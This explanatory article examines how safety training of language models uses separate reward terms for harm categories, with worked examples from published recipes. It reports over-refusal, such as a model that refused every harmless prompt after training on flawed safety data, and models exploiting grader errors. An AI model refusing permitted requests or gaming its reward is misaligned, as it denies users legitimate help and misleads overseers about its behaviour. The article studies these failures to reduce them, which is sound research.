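# Separate reward terms for each category of harm in the safety training of language models, and their side effects

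## What is a reward term for one category of harm?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of writing. This leaves it able to produce useful text, such as recipes and proofs, but also harmful text, such as bomb-making instructions. They then train it to answer well as an assistant, and part of this training concerns safety.

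Much safety training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a number for each one, and is adjusted to favor answers that get higher numbers. This number is the reward, and it is usually made up of several reward terms. One term may score how useful an answer is, and another how harmful. Developers can measure all harm with a single number, called a pooled safety score, or they can use a separate term, called a category term, for each kind of harm, such as self-harm, hate speech or weapons. A category term is a bonus when positive and a penalty when negative. All the terms affect the same model, so a penalty meant for one kind of harm can also change unrelated answers.

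### How the training works

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the principle with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F but starts with no rule for doing so. The designer specifies only how it earns points, which is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, switching that earned points becomes more frequent, until the thermostat follows something like a rule of turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

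For a language model the prompt takes the place of the room temperature, and a complete response takes the place of the switch. One round of training goes like this:

1. The training program picks a prompt from a prepared set.
2. The model writes several responses. Each token is a random draw from the model's probabilities, so the responses differ.
3. A grader scores each response. The grader may be a model trained on human comparisons of answers, a guard model (a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe), or another language model with written instructions.
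4. An update changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, by a small amount. High-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less.

The score usually covers the whole response, so it doesn't show which sentence in a long answer was dangerous.

Whether a score counts as high depends on the training algorithm. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for safety training. GRPO compares each response's score only with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. If every response to a prompt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

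Graders make mistakes, and a model under training will drift towards responses that exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for a further penalty, which has nothing to do with harm. It is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. For every token the program compares the current probability with the frozen copy's and charges

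β × (log of current probability − log of original probability).

Suppose the frozen copy gave a word a probability of 0.1 and the model now gives it 0.4. The difference in logs is about 1.39. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets β to 0.1, which reduces the reward for this word by about 0.14. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy but leaves it less room to increase its score.

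For side effects the KL penalty matters a good deal, because it restrains changes that no grader looks at. It has two weaknesses here. It measures drift only on the prompts in the training set, so a kind of harmless question that never appears there gets no direct protection. And some developers leave it out: *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as recent cases. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a compromise in which the penalty applies on benign prompts only. Answers to harmful requests can then move a long way while ordinary answers stay near their starting point. (The "category-aware" reward in that recipe separates harmful prompts from benign ones. It has no separate terms for different harms.)

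### Lists of harms

The categories come from a taxonomy, which is a list of harms with a definition for each. Two public lists from Peking University appear often in this research. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, July 2023) contains 30,207 question-and-answer pairs with labels for 14 categories, and Dai and colleagues used the same 14 for Safe RLHF. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains 265,000 pairs, with 19 categories and three levels of severity. The table groups the categories in both lists by rough subject so that they can be compared.

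| Subject | The 14 categories of BeaverTails and Safe RLHF | The 19 categories of PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse and prejudice | Hate speech, offensive language; discrimination, stereotype, injustice | Insulting behaviour; discriminatory behaviour |
| Violence and injury | Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement; terrorism, organised crime; self-harm; child abuse; animal abuse | Violence; physical harm; psychological harm; human trafficking; animal abuse |
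| Money and property | Financial crime, property crime, theft | Economic crime; white-collar crime; copyright issues |
| Drugs and weapons | Drug abuse, weapons, banned substance | Drugs |
| Privacy and computers | Privacy violation | Privacy violation; cybercrime |
| Sex | Sexually explicit, adult content | Sexual content |
| Politics and the public | Controversial topics, politics | Endangering national security; disrupting public order; endangering public health; environmental damage |
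| Deceit and misconduct | Misinformation regarding ethics, laws and safety; non-violent unethical behaviour | Mental manipulation |

The list of harm categories determines which separate penalties a developer can use. The shorter list's 14 categories include self-harm, which Dai and colleagues define as self-inflicted harm or content that promotes it. The longer list has no self-harm category, and its closest categories are physical harm and psychological harm. A developer can't penalize weapons alone with either list, because the shorter one groups weapons with drugs and the longer one has no weapons category.

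The three severity levels of PKU-SafeRLHF mostly measure how many people an event affects, so few developers would want to use them directly as penalty sizes. Minor harm is slight, legal, and can be put right without outside help. Moderate harm requires the authorities or professionals. Severe harm affects groups and takes national or international resources to repair. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the conference version of the paper, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) put 13.5% of the unsafe pairs in the minor level, 72.5% in the moderate and 14% in the severe. The moderate level includes the death of one person and depression that may end in suicide, but also embezzlement. A developer who took penalty sizes straight from these levels would therefore penalize an answer that helps one person die no more than an answer that helps an official take bribes.

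Categories also overlap. In the BeaverTails data, the labels for discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.408, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always go together. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the correlation is 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime, and 0.33 between violence and physical harm.

The BeaverTails team first used its 14 harm categories to help human annotators agree. For two weeks it had asked annotators only whether an exchange was harmful, and their answers diverged too much to use, notably on how an assistant should treat topics like gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. When the team asked about each of the 14 harms separately, agreement in its quality checks rose by about 15%. It then combined the answers into one label, which marks an exchange as safe only if it is clear of all 14 harms. For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained a grader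 on this label and on rankings of which response was more harmful, and the grader returns one number. Like many papers that list harm categories, Safe RLHF therefore has a detailed taxonomy but a pooled safety score, and its results are evidence about pooled scores.

### From a list to a reward

With a separate term for each category, the reward for a response has the general form

R = H + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

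where H is the helpfulness score, each s is the grader's score for one category (say from 0 for harmless to 1 for clearly harmful), and each w is the weight on that category, negative for a penalty. The KL penalty comes off the total. A pooled score shrinks the formula to R = H + ws, with one weight and one number for harm of any kind.

In the longer formula, a harm that fits two categories is penalized twice. An answer that explains how an executive could hide embezzled money falls under both economic crime and white-collar crime, so with a penalty of 1 for each, it loses 2. Giving every category the same weight therefore does not reproduce a pooled score. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes one remedy. It trains a model to interview psychiatric patients, with a penalty of 3.0 for proposing something clinically contraindicated, 2.0 for inventing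 facts, 1.5 for rating a case as less urgent than it is, and five others. The penalties fall into two groups of four, and only the most severe fault in each group counts. These faults are specific to clinical interviews and no general taxonomy lists them, but the penalties are calculated in the same way as category terms.

Separate terms also make the grader's task harder. Ji, Hong and colleagues trained a classifier on their 19 categories. It distinguished safe from unsafe correctly 93% of the time, but it identified the exact set of categories in only 71.3% of cases. Its accuracy on severity was 85%, and it caught fewer than half of the minor harms. A developer who used this classifier and replaced one pooled penalty with 19 separate ones would have to rely on its category labels, which are noticeably less accurate than its safe-or-unsafe labels.

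Some recipes fall between the two designs. Wang and colleagues ask the judge about ten harms separately, including self-harm, with specific instructions for each. They then combine the ten answers into a single reward of −1 for an unsafe response, +1.25 for a safe one, and +2.5 for a safe one that is also friendly and constructive. This reward doesn't show which category an unsafe response violated.

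### Four ways for a category to enter training

The most visible way to treat a category separately is to give it its own penalty, with its own weight in the formula above. Raising the weight on weapons increases the penalty for a given amount of weapons content and leaves the other penalties unchanged.

A category can also have its own target response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what a safe answer may contain. The model learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and declining while suggesting a better alternative. The category changes which responses earn a high score, but the size of the penalty can be the same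 for every category. OpenAI's earlier rule-based rewards similarly matched categories to kinds of refusal.

A developer can also set a maximum for the average harm score and let the training program adjust the weight of the harm penalty until the model stays under that maximum. Dai and colleagues formulate this method for any number of harms, each with its own limit, but their experiments use a single limit on all harms combined.

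The fourth way is through the mix of training prompts, which is easy to overlook because no explicit weight is set. Training maximises the average reward over all prompts, so a category counts in proportion to how often it comes up. Suppose 1% of prompts concern self-harm, with a penalty of 5 per unit of harm, and 10% concern weapons, with a penalty of 1. If the responses are equally harmful in both categories, self-harm contributes 0.05 per unit of harm to the average and weapons contribute 0.10. Weapons therefore have twice as much influence on training, even though their penalty is five times smaller. A developer who collects prompts from wherever they are plentiful sets these weights by accident. Ji, Hong and colleagues suspect this happened with BeaverTails, because its prompts all came from the internet, which may have left some categories with very few. For their own dataset, they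 had models write prompts for each category separately. Dai and colleagues adjusted their mix before every round of training, and from the second round on they added prompts that had made the previous model respond unsafely.

### Why developers want separate terms

The simplest reason to use separate terms is that harms differ in severity. A rude joke should not receive the same penalty as workable instructions for obtaining a pathogen, but a pooled score that only marks whether a response is unsafe penalizes both equally. A single score can partly solve this by grading severity. Yuan and colleagues use a safety score that is zero for serious violations and intermediate for borderline ones.

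The other reason is that a good answer differs between categories. A short refusal is usually enough when someone asks for working malware, because the danger lies in the content itself. But someone who writes that they want to die is in danger whether or not the model says anything harmful, and a short refusal leaves them without help. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, according to the summary in Aubrey Daniels' *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, call for a refusal that acknowledges the person's emotional state in cases of self-harm, and a firm refusal with a brief apology for clearly unsafe requests. The friendliness bonus in Wang and colleagues' recipe is cruder, because it doubles the reward for a constructive refusal in every category, including malware.

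Separate rules are also easier to revise one at a time. When OpenAI changed the test in its illicit wrongdoing policy to whether an answer would materially help someone do harm, it could rewrite the specification for that category. Changing one rule may still affect the model's behaviour on other categories.

### A worked example

Suppose a user sends a message about wanting to hurt themselves, and the model produces three answers. One is a curt refusal. One is supportive: it takes the distress seriously, asks about immediate danger and points to people who can help. One gives methods. The grader scores each for helpfulness and for self-harm, and the reward is helpfulness minus the penalty weight times the harm score. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

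| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm score | Reward at weight 1 | Reward at weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Supportive answer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Answer giving methods | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −8.6 |

The answer that gives methods scores 0.9 for helpfulness because helpfulness is judged separately from harm. The BeaverTails annotators also judged the two separately, and under their rules a thorough guide to making methamphetamine is both helpful and extremely harmful. The supportive answer's harm score of 0.1 is a grader's error. The answer is harmless, but it discusses suicide at length, and a classifier can easily mistake some of that discussion for harmful content.

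The supportive answer scores highest by a wide margin at a weight of 1, but the curt refusal scores highest at a weight of 10, even though the grader still rates the supportive answer as far more helpful and almost harmless. The two tie at a weight of 6, where the supportive answer's score of 0.8 − 6 × 0.1 equals the refusal's 0.2. If the weight is below about 0.12, the answer giving methods scores highest. Between about 0.12 and 6, the supportive answer does, as the penalty's designer intended.

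The upper end of that range depends on the grader's error on the supportive answer. That answer leads by 0.6 in helpfulness, so it loses its lead when the penalty weight reaches 0.6 divided by the error. An error of 0.05 would put that limit at 12, and an error of 0.2 would put it at 3. A developer who doubles the weight out of caution needs a grader with half the error on good answers to keep the same lead.

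Under GRPO the damage also comes late. With all three answers in the group and a weight of 10, the normalised scores are about +0.76 for the refusal, +0.66 for support and −1.41 for methods. Training makes both acceptable answers more probable, by nearly the same amount, because both score far above the third. Once the model has learned to stop giving methods, the groups contain only refusals and supportive answers. In a group with one of each, normalisation turns the 0.4 gap between their rewards into scores of +1 for the refusal and −1 for support. From then on, training steadily pushes the model towards the curt refusal, while the harm score keeps improving, from 0.1 to 0.

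Yuan and colleagues multiply helpfulness by safety instead of adding the two scores. If safety is 1 minus the harm score, the three answers get 0.2, 0.72 and 0.045, and the supportive answer scores highest without the developers having to choose a weight. The same small error now lowers the supportive answer's reward by a tenth, however seriously the developers take self-harm. But without a weight, they can't penalize one harm more than another unless they build the difference into the safety score.

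Dai and colleagues ran the closest real experiment, though with one pooled safety score rather than a score for each category. They trained models on helpfulness minus a fixed weight times harm, at seven weights from 0.01 to 100. At 0.01 and 0.5, the models gained helpfulness at the expense of safety, and at 5, 10 and 100 they gained safety at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as adjusting the weight during training to keep average harm under a limit. Their harm scores use a different scale from the example's, so the weights do not carry over. A developer with 14 category terms would also have 14 weights to search over instead of one.

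## How do rule-based rewards set a different target for each kind of request?

In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, the harm category of a request determines which kind of answer should score highest. A short calculation then finds weights that give that answer the highest score, which avoids the search over many weights. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes every step from the written policy to the trained model, which makes this the best documented early design.

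*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an earlier version of the idea. A GPT-4 classifier used a rubric to sort each answer into a class, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. This classification contributed to the reward on some of the training prompts. The 2024 method replaced the single multiple-choice question with many yes-or-no questions.

OpenAI wanted written rules partly because errors in human ratings had been slow to fix. In one experiment, annotators ranking answers about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting a preference like that often means collecting the ratings again, whereas developers can edit a written rule and rerun the fitting.

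### From harm category to response type

The method starts with a content policy, a taxonomy that defines which requests count as unsafe. A behaviour policy then assigns a response type to each category in the taxonomy. Mu and colleagues used a simplified content policy with four areas, each of which includes both harmless and harmful requests.

| Area | The model should answer | The model should decline | Kind of refusal |
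|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | Classifying, translating or summarising a text; education | Illegal sexual content | Brief |
| Hate speech | Classification, historical summaries | Hateful content | Brief |
| Criminal advice | Classification, news accounts, historical summaries | Advice or instructions for wrongdoing | Brief |
| Self-harm | Neutral, discouraging or recovery content; fiction | Expressions of intent; requests for methods or encouragement | Supportive |

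A brief refusal ("hard refusal" in the paper) contains only a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A supportive refusal ("soft refusal") acknowledges how the person feels and gently encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods. The third response type, full compliance, covers ordinary requests and those that only look dangerous, such as a request to label a passage as hateful or not.

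A moderation model, trained to detect unsafe content, sorted about 6,700 prompts into these types. A wrong label matters more here than under a simple penalty, where mistaking one harm for another makes the penalty too large or too small. If the moderation model labels a malware request "comply", the reward favors an answer over a refusal, at least until the grader detects the disallowed content. Human labellers who reviewed the same prompts agreed with 96% of the automatic labels for supportive refusal, 90% of those for brief refusal and 85% of those for compliance.

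### Turning rules into numbers

The rules consist of 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer. Examples are "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" and "encourages the user to seek professional help". Mu and colleagues had observed that language models are more accurate at checking narrow points like these than at rating an answer against a whole policy.

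The same proposition can count for or against an answer, depending on the kind of refusal required. A supportive refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, but doing so is a flaw in a brief refusal. Judgmental language makes either kind unacceptable. One rule for supportive refusals ranks answers higher if they provide no links or other specific resources. This would deal with the US hotline problem, but it would also lower the score of an answer that gave the right local number.

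The grader is a language model that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. Mu and colleagues chose it because it labelled disallowed content more precisely. For each proposition, the grader receives a description of the policy and a few examples, and must output "yes" or "no". The method uses the probability that the grader assigns to "yes", so an answer might score 0.95 for "contains an apology". These probabilities are the features used to build the reward.

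Five more features describe the answer as a whole. Each is the probability that the answer belongs to one of five classes:

- ideal;
- acceptable, with imperfect style;
- unacceptable, but without disallowed content;
- illogical;
- containing disallowed content.

The program multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define each class, then rescales the five results so that they add up to 1. The real definition of an ideal brief refusal has more parts, but if it needed only an apology (0.95), a statement of inability (0.98) and no additional content (0.90), the score for "ideal" before rescaling would be about 0.84.

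Brief refusals use 15 propositions and supportive refusals 18, while compliance uses 13. With the five classes added, the three response types have 20, 23 and 18 features. The reward for an answer is

R = H + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where H is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. This looks like the general formula for category terms, but most of the terms here measure a quality of the answer, such as whether it apologises, and not a kind of harm. Harm from all four areas goes into a single proposition, "disallowed content", so as a measure of harm this is a pooled safety score.

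### How the weights are fitted

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues needed answers whose correct order they already knew. They had a helpful-only model write four answers to each prompt on instruction. For a request that deserves a brief refusal, these were one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one answer with the forbidden content. The rules put the four in order. The fitting program then adjusts the weights until the total reward gives the same order, using a formula called the hinge loss:

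loss = max(0, 1 + R of the worse answer − R of the better answer).

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Otherwise it equals the shortfall, and the program changes the weights to reduce it.

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the two possible answers are a brief, polite refusal and a refusal that scolds the user. The helpfulness model scores the scolding one higher because it is longer. The example has only two features to keep the arithmetic short, and all its numbers are invented.

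| | Helpfulness | "Ideal" | "Judgmental" | Reward at weights 0 and 0 | Reward at weights 1 and −0.5 | Reward at weights 1.5 and −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.175 | 1.61 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.525 | 0.29 |
| Loss | | | | 1.60 | 0.35 | 0 |

With both weights at zero, only helpfulness counts, and the scolding refusal outscores the polite one by 0.6, so the loss is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The program raises the weight on "ideal", where the polite refusal scores higher, and lowers the weight on "judgmental", where the scolding refusal scores higher. At weights of 1 and −0.5, the polite refusal ranks first, but by only 0.65, so the loss is still 0.35. At 1.5 and −0.8, it leads by 1.32. Because that lead is greater than 1, the loss is zero and this pair stops affecting the weights.

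The weights therefore grow only about as large as needed to override the helpfulness model. OpenAI explained in its announcement of the method that the rules should enforce the safety preferences without changing the final reward more than necessary, so that the helpfulness model can still guide things like writing style. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

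The weights are set for each response type rather than each harm category. Hate speech, criminal advice and erotic content all share the weights for brief refusals. A slur and a working piece of malware both count as disallowed content, and the hinge loss requires the same margin over each. A developer who wanted a wider margin for malware would have to give it its own response type or add a feature for it. Self-harm is an exception in practice because it is the only area that leads to supportive refusals, so the weights for those refusals work as a category term for self-harm.

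### A weak grader causes over-refusal

Everything in the reward except H comes from the grader, and the grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size. Mu and colleagues tested four sizes. The largest was comparable to GPT-4, and the next largest used about 0.5% as much training compute. The table gives each grader's average accuracy on the propositions, followed by its ranking error rate, which is how often the reward built on that grader put a flawed answer above the ideal one.

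| Grader | Accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, brief refusal | Ranking errors, supportive refusal | Ranking errors, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The accuracy figures come from 518 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand and also used to tune the grader's instructions, so the figures are probably slightly too high. Even the large grader was right only 82.9% of the time about whether an answer fully complied with the request, compared with 99.6% of the time about threatening language.

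At every grader size, errors were most frequent for requests that the model should answer. The trained models showed the same pattern. As the grader grew, over-refusal fell, while safety stayed about constant. A developer who checked only for harmful answers would see almost no difference between a poor grader and a good one, because a poor grader mainly makes the model refuse more harmless questions.

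### What the trained models did

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of their large model, all trained by reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm related to GRPO. The first was trained on helpfulness data alone. The second was also trained on human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The third used the rule-based reward.

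Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They labeled 283 of the test prompts as harmless and 70 as calling for a brief refusal.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed more than half of the unsafe answers and increased needless refusals by about one percentage point. Training on human safety data removed all of the unsafe answers, but the model then refused 15% of harmless requests.

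The safety column makes the models look safer on harmful prompts than they were, because it counts answers to all prompts, and four-fifths of the prompts were harmless. If every unsafe answer was a response to one of the 70 harmful prompts, the rule-trained model's 2.7% would be about ten answers, or one harmful request in seven. For the model trained only on helpfulness, it would be about one in three. A larger test gives a clearer measure because the moderation model had flagged all 790 of its prompts as unsafe. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The rule-based grader classified 96.0% of the rule-trained model's answers as free of disallowed content, compared with 99.8% for the model trained with human safety data and 69.3% for the model trained only on helpfulness. Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta that was not used in the training,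 ranked the models in the same order, at 95.2%, 98.8% and 85.7%.

The paper's main result is an F1 score, which combines the two columns of the table into one number and gives them equal weight. The rule-based reward gets 97.1, helpfulness training 95.8 and human safety data 91.7. The helpfulness-trained model therefore scores higher than the model trained on human safety data, even though the first had no safety training and the second had a perfect safety record. Few developers would weight the two rates equally for requests for criminal advice, so the rates are more useful separately.

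The rules had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the rule-trained model scored 74.4% and the model trained only for helpfulness scored 75.9%. This was the largest drop on any of the four tests, but it could be chance, since each score had a standard error of nearly a point. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two models scored 38.8% and 38.5%. They were within a point of each other on HellaSwag and Lambada, two tests of predicting how a text continues.

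Mu and colleagues report no results by harm category in the main text or the appendix. Their automatic test had 1,338 prompts spread about evenly over the categories, so they could have split the results, but they give only totals and scores by response type. They also didn't train a model with one category left out. Their experiments therefore can't show whether the rules worked better for hate speech than for criminal advice, or whether training on one category changed the model's behavior in another.

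### Fitted weights against hand-set weights

One experiment by Mu and colleagues bears on how large a safety term should be. Instead of using the fitted weights, they assigned a value to each class by hand: 1 for an ideal answer, 1/3 for acceptable style, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical answer, and −1 for disallowed content. They trained one model with these values and another with the values multiplied by ten. The table compares both with other versions of the same medium-sized model, as scored by the automatic grader.

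| Reward | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Brief refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Fitted rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set rules | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set rules, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human safety data plus fitted rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |

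(In the paper's own table of these results, the headings of the first two measures appear to be swapped for most rows. As printed, the model with human safety data would be the least safe and would hardly ever over-refuse, which contradicts the paper's text and its other results. The text also credits the rules with cutting that model's over-refusals by 16 points, and this fits the move from 75.3 to 91.7.)

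Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Compared with the fitted rules, the tenfold version scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 6 points lower on harmless requests, and its refusals were less often in the ideal style. Dai and colleagues found the same trade-off with a pooled penalty. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weights' size, though, because the two versions also used different features. The hand-set version used only the five classes, with the same values for every response type, whereas the fitted version also used the individual propositions and had separate weights for each type.

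In the last row, the rules correct a reward model that is already too cautious. The weights are fitted to the total reward, which includes any bias in the existing reward model, so they can offset that bias. Adding rules to the human safety data recovered most of the lost helpfulness and kept most of the good refusal style, but lowered safety by three points. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the rules cut over-refusal by about 10 points and slightly improved safety.

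Mu and colleagues also tested whether the rule-based reward was needed, since the model had already learned from examples of ideal answers before reinforcement learning began. After training on the examples alone, 56.2% of its brief refusals were in the ideal style. After further reinforcement learning with the helpfulness score and no rules, that figure fell to 0%, while the share of answers without disallowed content went from 89.7% to 89.2%. The model kept most of what it had learned about when to refuse, but it lost the ideal style because nothing in the reward favored it.

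### Two side effects of the training data

The most extreme side effect in the paper came from the human safety data. After the first training run with these data, the model had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the test set.

The cause was a gap in the annotators' instructions. Mu and colleagues had asked them for varied answers to each prompt but had not specified how many harmless prompts should include a refusal among the low-rated answers, and only a third did. As a result, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a refusal of a harmless question almost as high as a helpful answer, so the language model could refuse everything and lose almost no reward. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

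To fix this, the team took each harmless prompt and replaced one of its inferior answers with a refusal from a list of about 50. The model with "human safety data" in the tables above includes this fix, but it still refused 15% of harmless requests in the human evaluation.

This failure is evidence about a reward model trained on human ratings rather than about a category term, though a category term could fail in the same way if its grader learned mostly from requests that deserve a refusal. The rule-based reward is less exposed because, on a prompt marked "comply", the rules directly lower the score of a refusal, so no reward model has to infer this from examples. The mix of prompts still affects the result. When Mu and colleagues raised the ratio of prompts that call for a brief refusal to harmless ones, without changing the rules, the model became safer but also refused more harmless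 requests.

The other side effect was that, under the default settings, the model wrote poor supportive refusals to self-harm requests. The rules for a good answer were correct, but the model had too few prompts of this kind to learn them from. The paper puts these prompts at about a quarter of the number of harmless ones, though its own counts of 479 and 2,855 are closer to a sixth. When the team raised their number to match the harmless prompts, the style of the supportive refusals improved and the other safety measures did not get worse.

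This is the closest the paper comes to a result for a single harm category, and it is encouraging because more training on self-harm did no visible damage elsewhere. But only the automatic grader scored the supportive refusals, because the human evaluation contained no prompts that called for one. In the paper's example of an ideal answer to someone who asks how to kill themselves, the model expresses sympathy, suggests a mental health professional, and ends with "Unfortunately, I cannot help with that request." The rules favor a closing sentence like this because they count a statement of inability as desirable. Mu and colleagues did not test how it reads to a person in distress.

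### OpenAI's later use of the method

After the research, OpenAI announced that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in future models. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues described them as the method developed for GPT-4 and presented safe-completion training, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, as the next step for GPT-5. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the vocabulary of the newer method, reporting progress both in "safely completing unsafe requests" and in avoiding unnecessary refusals. These statements do not make clear whether rule-based terms are still part of the reward.

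## How do other published training recipes handle separate harms?

Few developers report giving each harm its own reward term. DeepMind did so in 2022 for its chatbot Sparrow. Most later recipes use harm categories at an earlier step, to choose training prompts or to decide what a good answer looks like, and then score safety with a single number. Companies don't have to publish their reward formulas, so private recipes may differ.

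### Sparrow and Llama 2

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lists 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind model that answers questions with the help of web search. Five cover hate and harassment: threats, sexual aggression, attacks on someone's identity, insults, and anything else hateful. Others forbid stereotypes, medical advice, conspiracy theories and pretending to have a body. A few, such as the rule to stay on topic, have nothing to do with harm.

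The researchers showed each participant one rule, asked them to steer a conversation so that Sparrow broke it, and had them report whether it did. They used these reports to train a single grader that estimates, from a conversation and the text of a rule, the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. Splitting harm into rules did not always make it easier to judge. When people rated the conversations again, they agreed only moderately on a catch-all rule against harm, and poorly on some of the subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

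The reward for a response is

R = P + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n − (βT + γI)

where P is a score for how much people would prefer the response, and each r is higher when the response follows one rule. T is the length in tokens, with a small charge β for each. I is 1 for a badly formatted response and 0 otherwise, and γ is large. Before adding P and the rule scores, the program rescales them by their running average and standard deviation, because they come from models with different ranges.

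Each r is a separate reward term, but the terms are averaged with equal weight. If all 23 rules count, each has a weight of 1/23, so the rule against threats counts no more than the rule against claiming to have a body. DeepMind used a stricter combination when Sparrow was answering users. The system produced eight candidate answers and picked the one with the highest product of a preference score and the geometric mean of the rule scores. If an answer scores 0.01 on one of 23 rules and 1 on the rest, the ordinary average is 0.96, while the geometric mean is 0.82.

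Training Sparrow on preference alone made people like its answers more, but it also broke rules more often. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, as did adding adversarial prompts to the training data, and doing both gave the lowest rate. The experiment turned all the rules on or off together, so it can't show how any single rule affected the others.

Meta chose a pooled score a year later. For *Llama 2* (2023), it trained one reward model on helpfulness and another on safety, on the theory that the two aims conflict and might confuse a single model. Training then switched between the two scores:

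- R = S if the prompt has a safety tag, or if S is below 0.15;
- R = H otherwise.

S is the safety score and H is the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The program then converts R to log-odds, rescales it and subtracts a KL penalty.

This design needs no weight between helpfulness and safety, but the reward changes abruptly at the safety threshold. On a prompt without a safety tag, a response with H = 0.9 earns 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe responses scored above it. On untagged prompts, training rewards those responses for helpfulness alone. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so a supportive answer to someone in distress earns more than a curt refusal only if the safety model scores it higher.

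OpenAI's rubric in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, also from 2023, separates some harms, with different options for hateful content, private personal information and extremist content.

### More than 40 categories, five kinds of answer

*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, expands the approach of Mu and colleagues. Its policy sorts requests into more than 40 safety categories and assigns them to five response types: comply, comply with a guideline, soft refusal, soft refusal with a guideline, and hard refusal. Meituan generates an answer of the right type for each request, has people evaluate it, and uses it as a training target.

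This gives each category its own target but no reward term of its own, because the model learns by imitating examples. The learned behavior may not last. In OpenAI's experiments, the ideal refusal style learned from examples disappeared during later reinforcement learning that did not reward it.

### Beam's pass-or-fail rule

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one of the more detailed recent accounts of safety training. Beam is the first open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the company Reflection. Reflection first trained two teacher models, one for coding and reasoning and one for values such as safety, accuracy and helpfulness. It then used on-policy distillation, which means it trained Beam to match the teachers' token probabilities on answers Beam itself had written.

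The safety teacher was first trained on supervised examples, 1.6% of which were safety examples covering every harm area in Reflection's policy. A model with the policy in its prompt answered each safety request. A judge removed answers that helped with harm or refused harmless requests, and a second model rewrote the reasoning so that it did not recite the policy. Reflection left the policy out of the prompt during training so that the teacher had to reason about safety without it.

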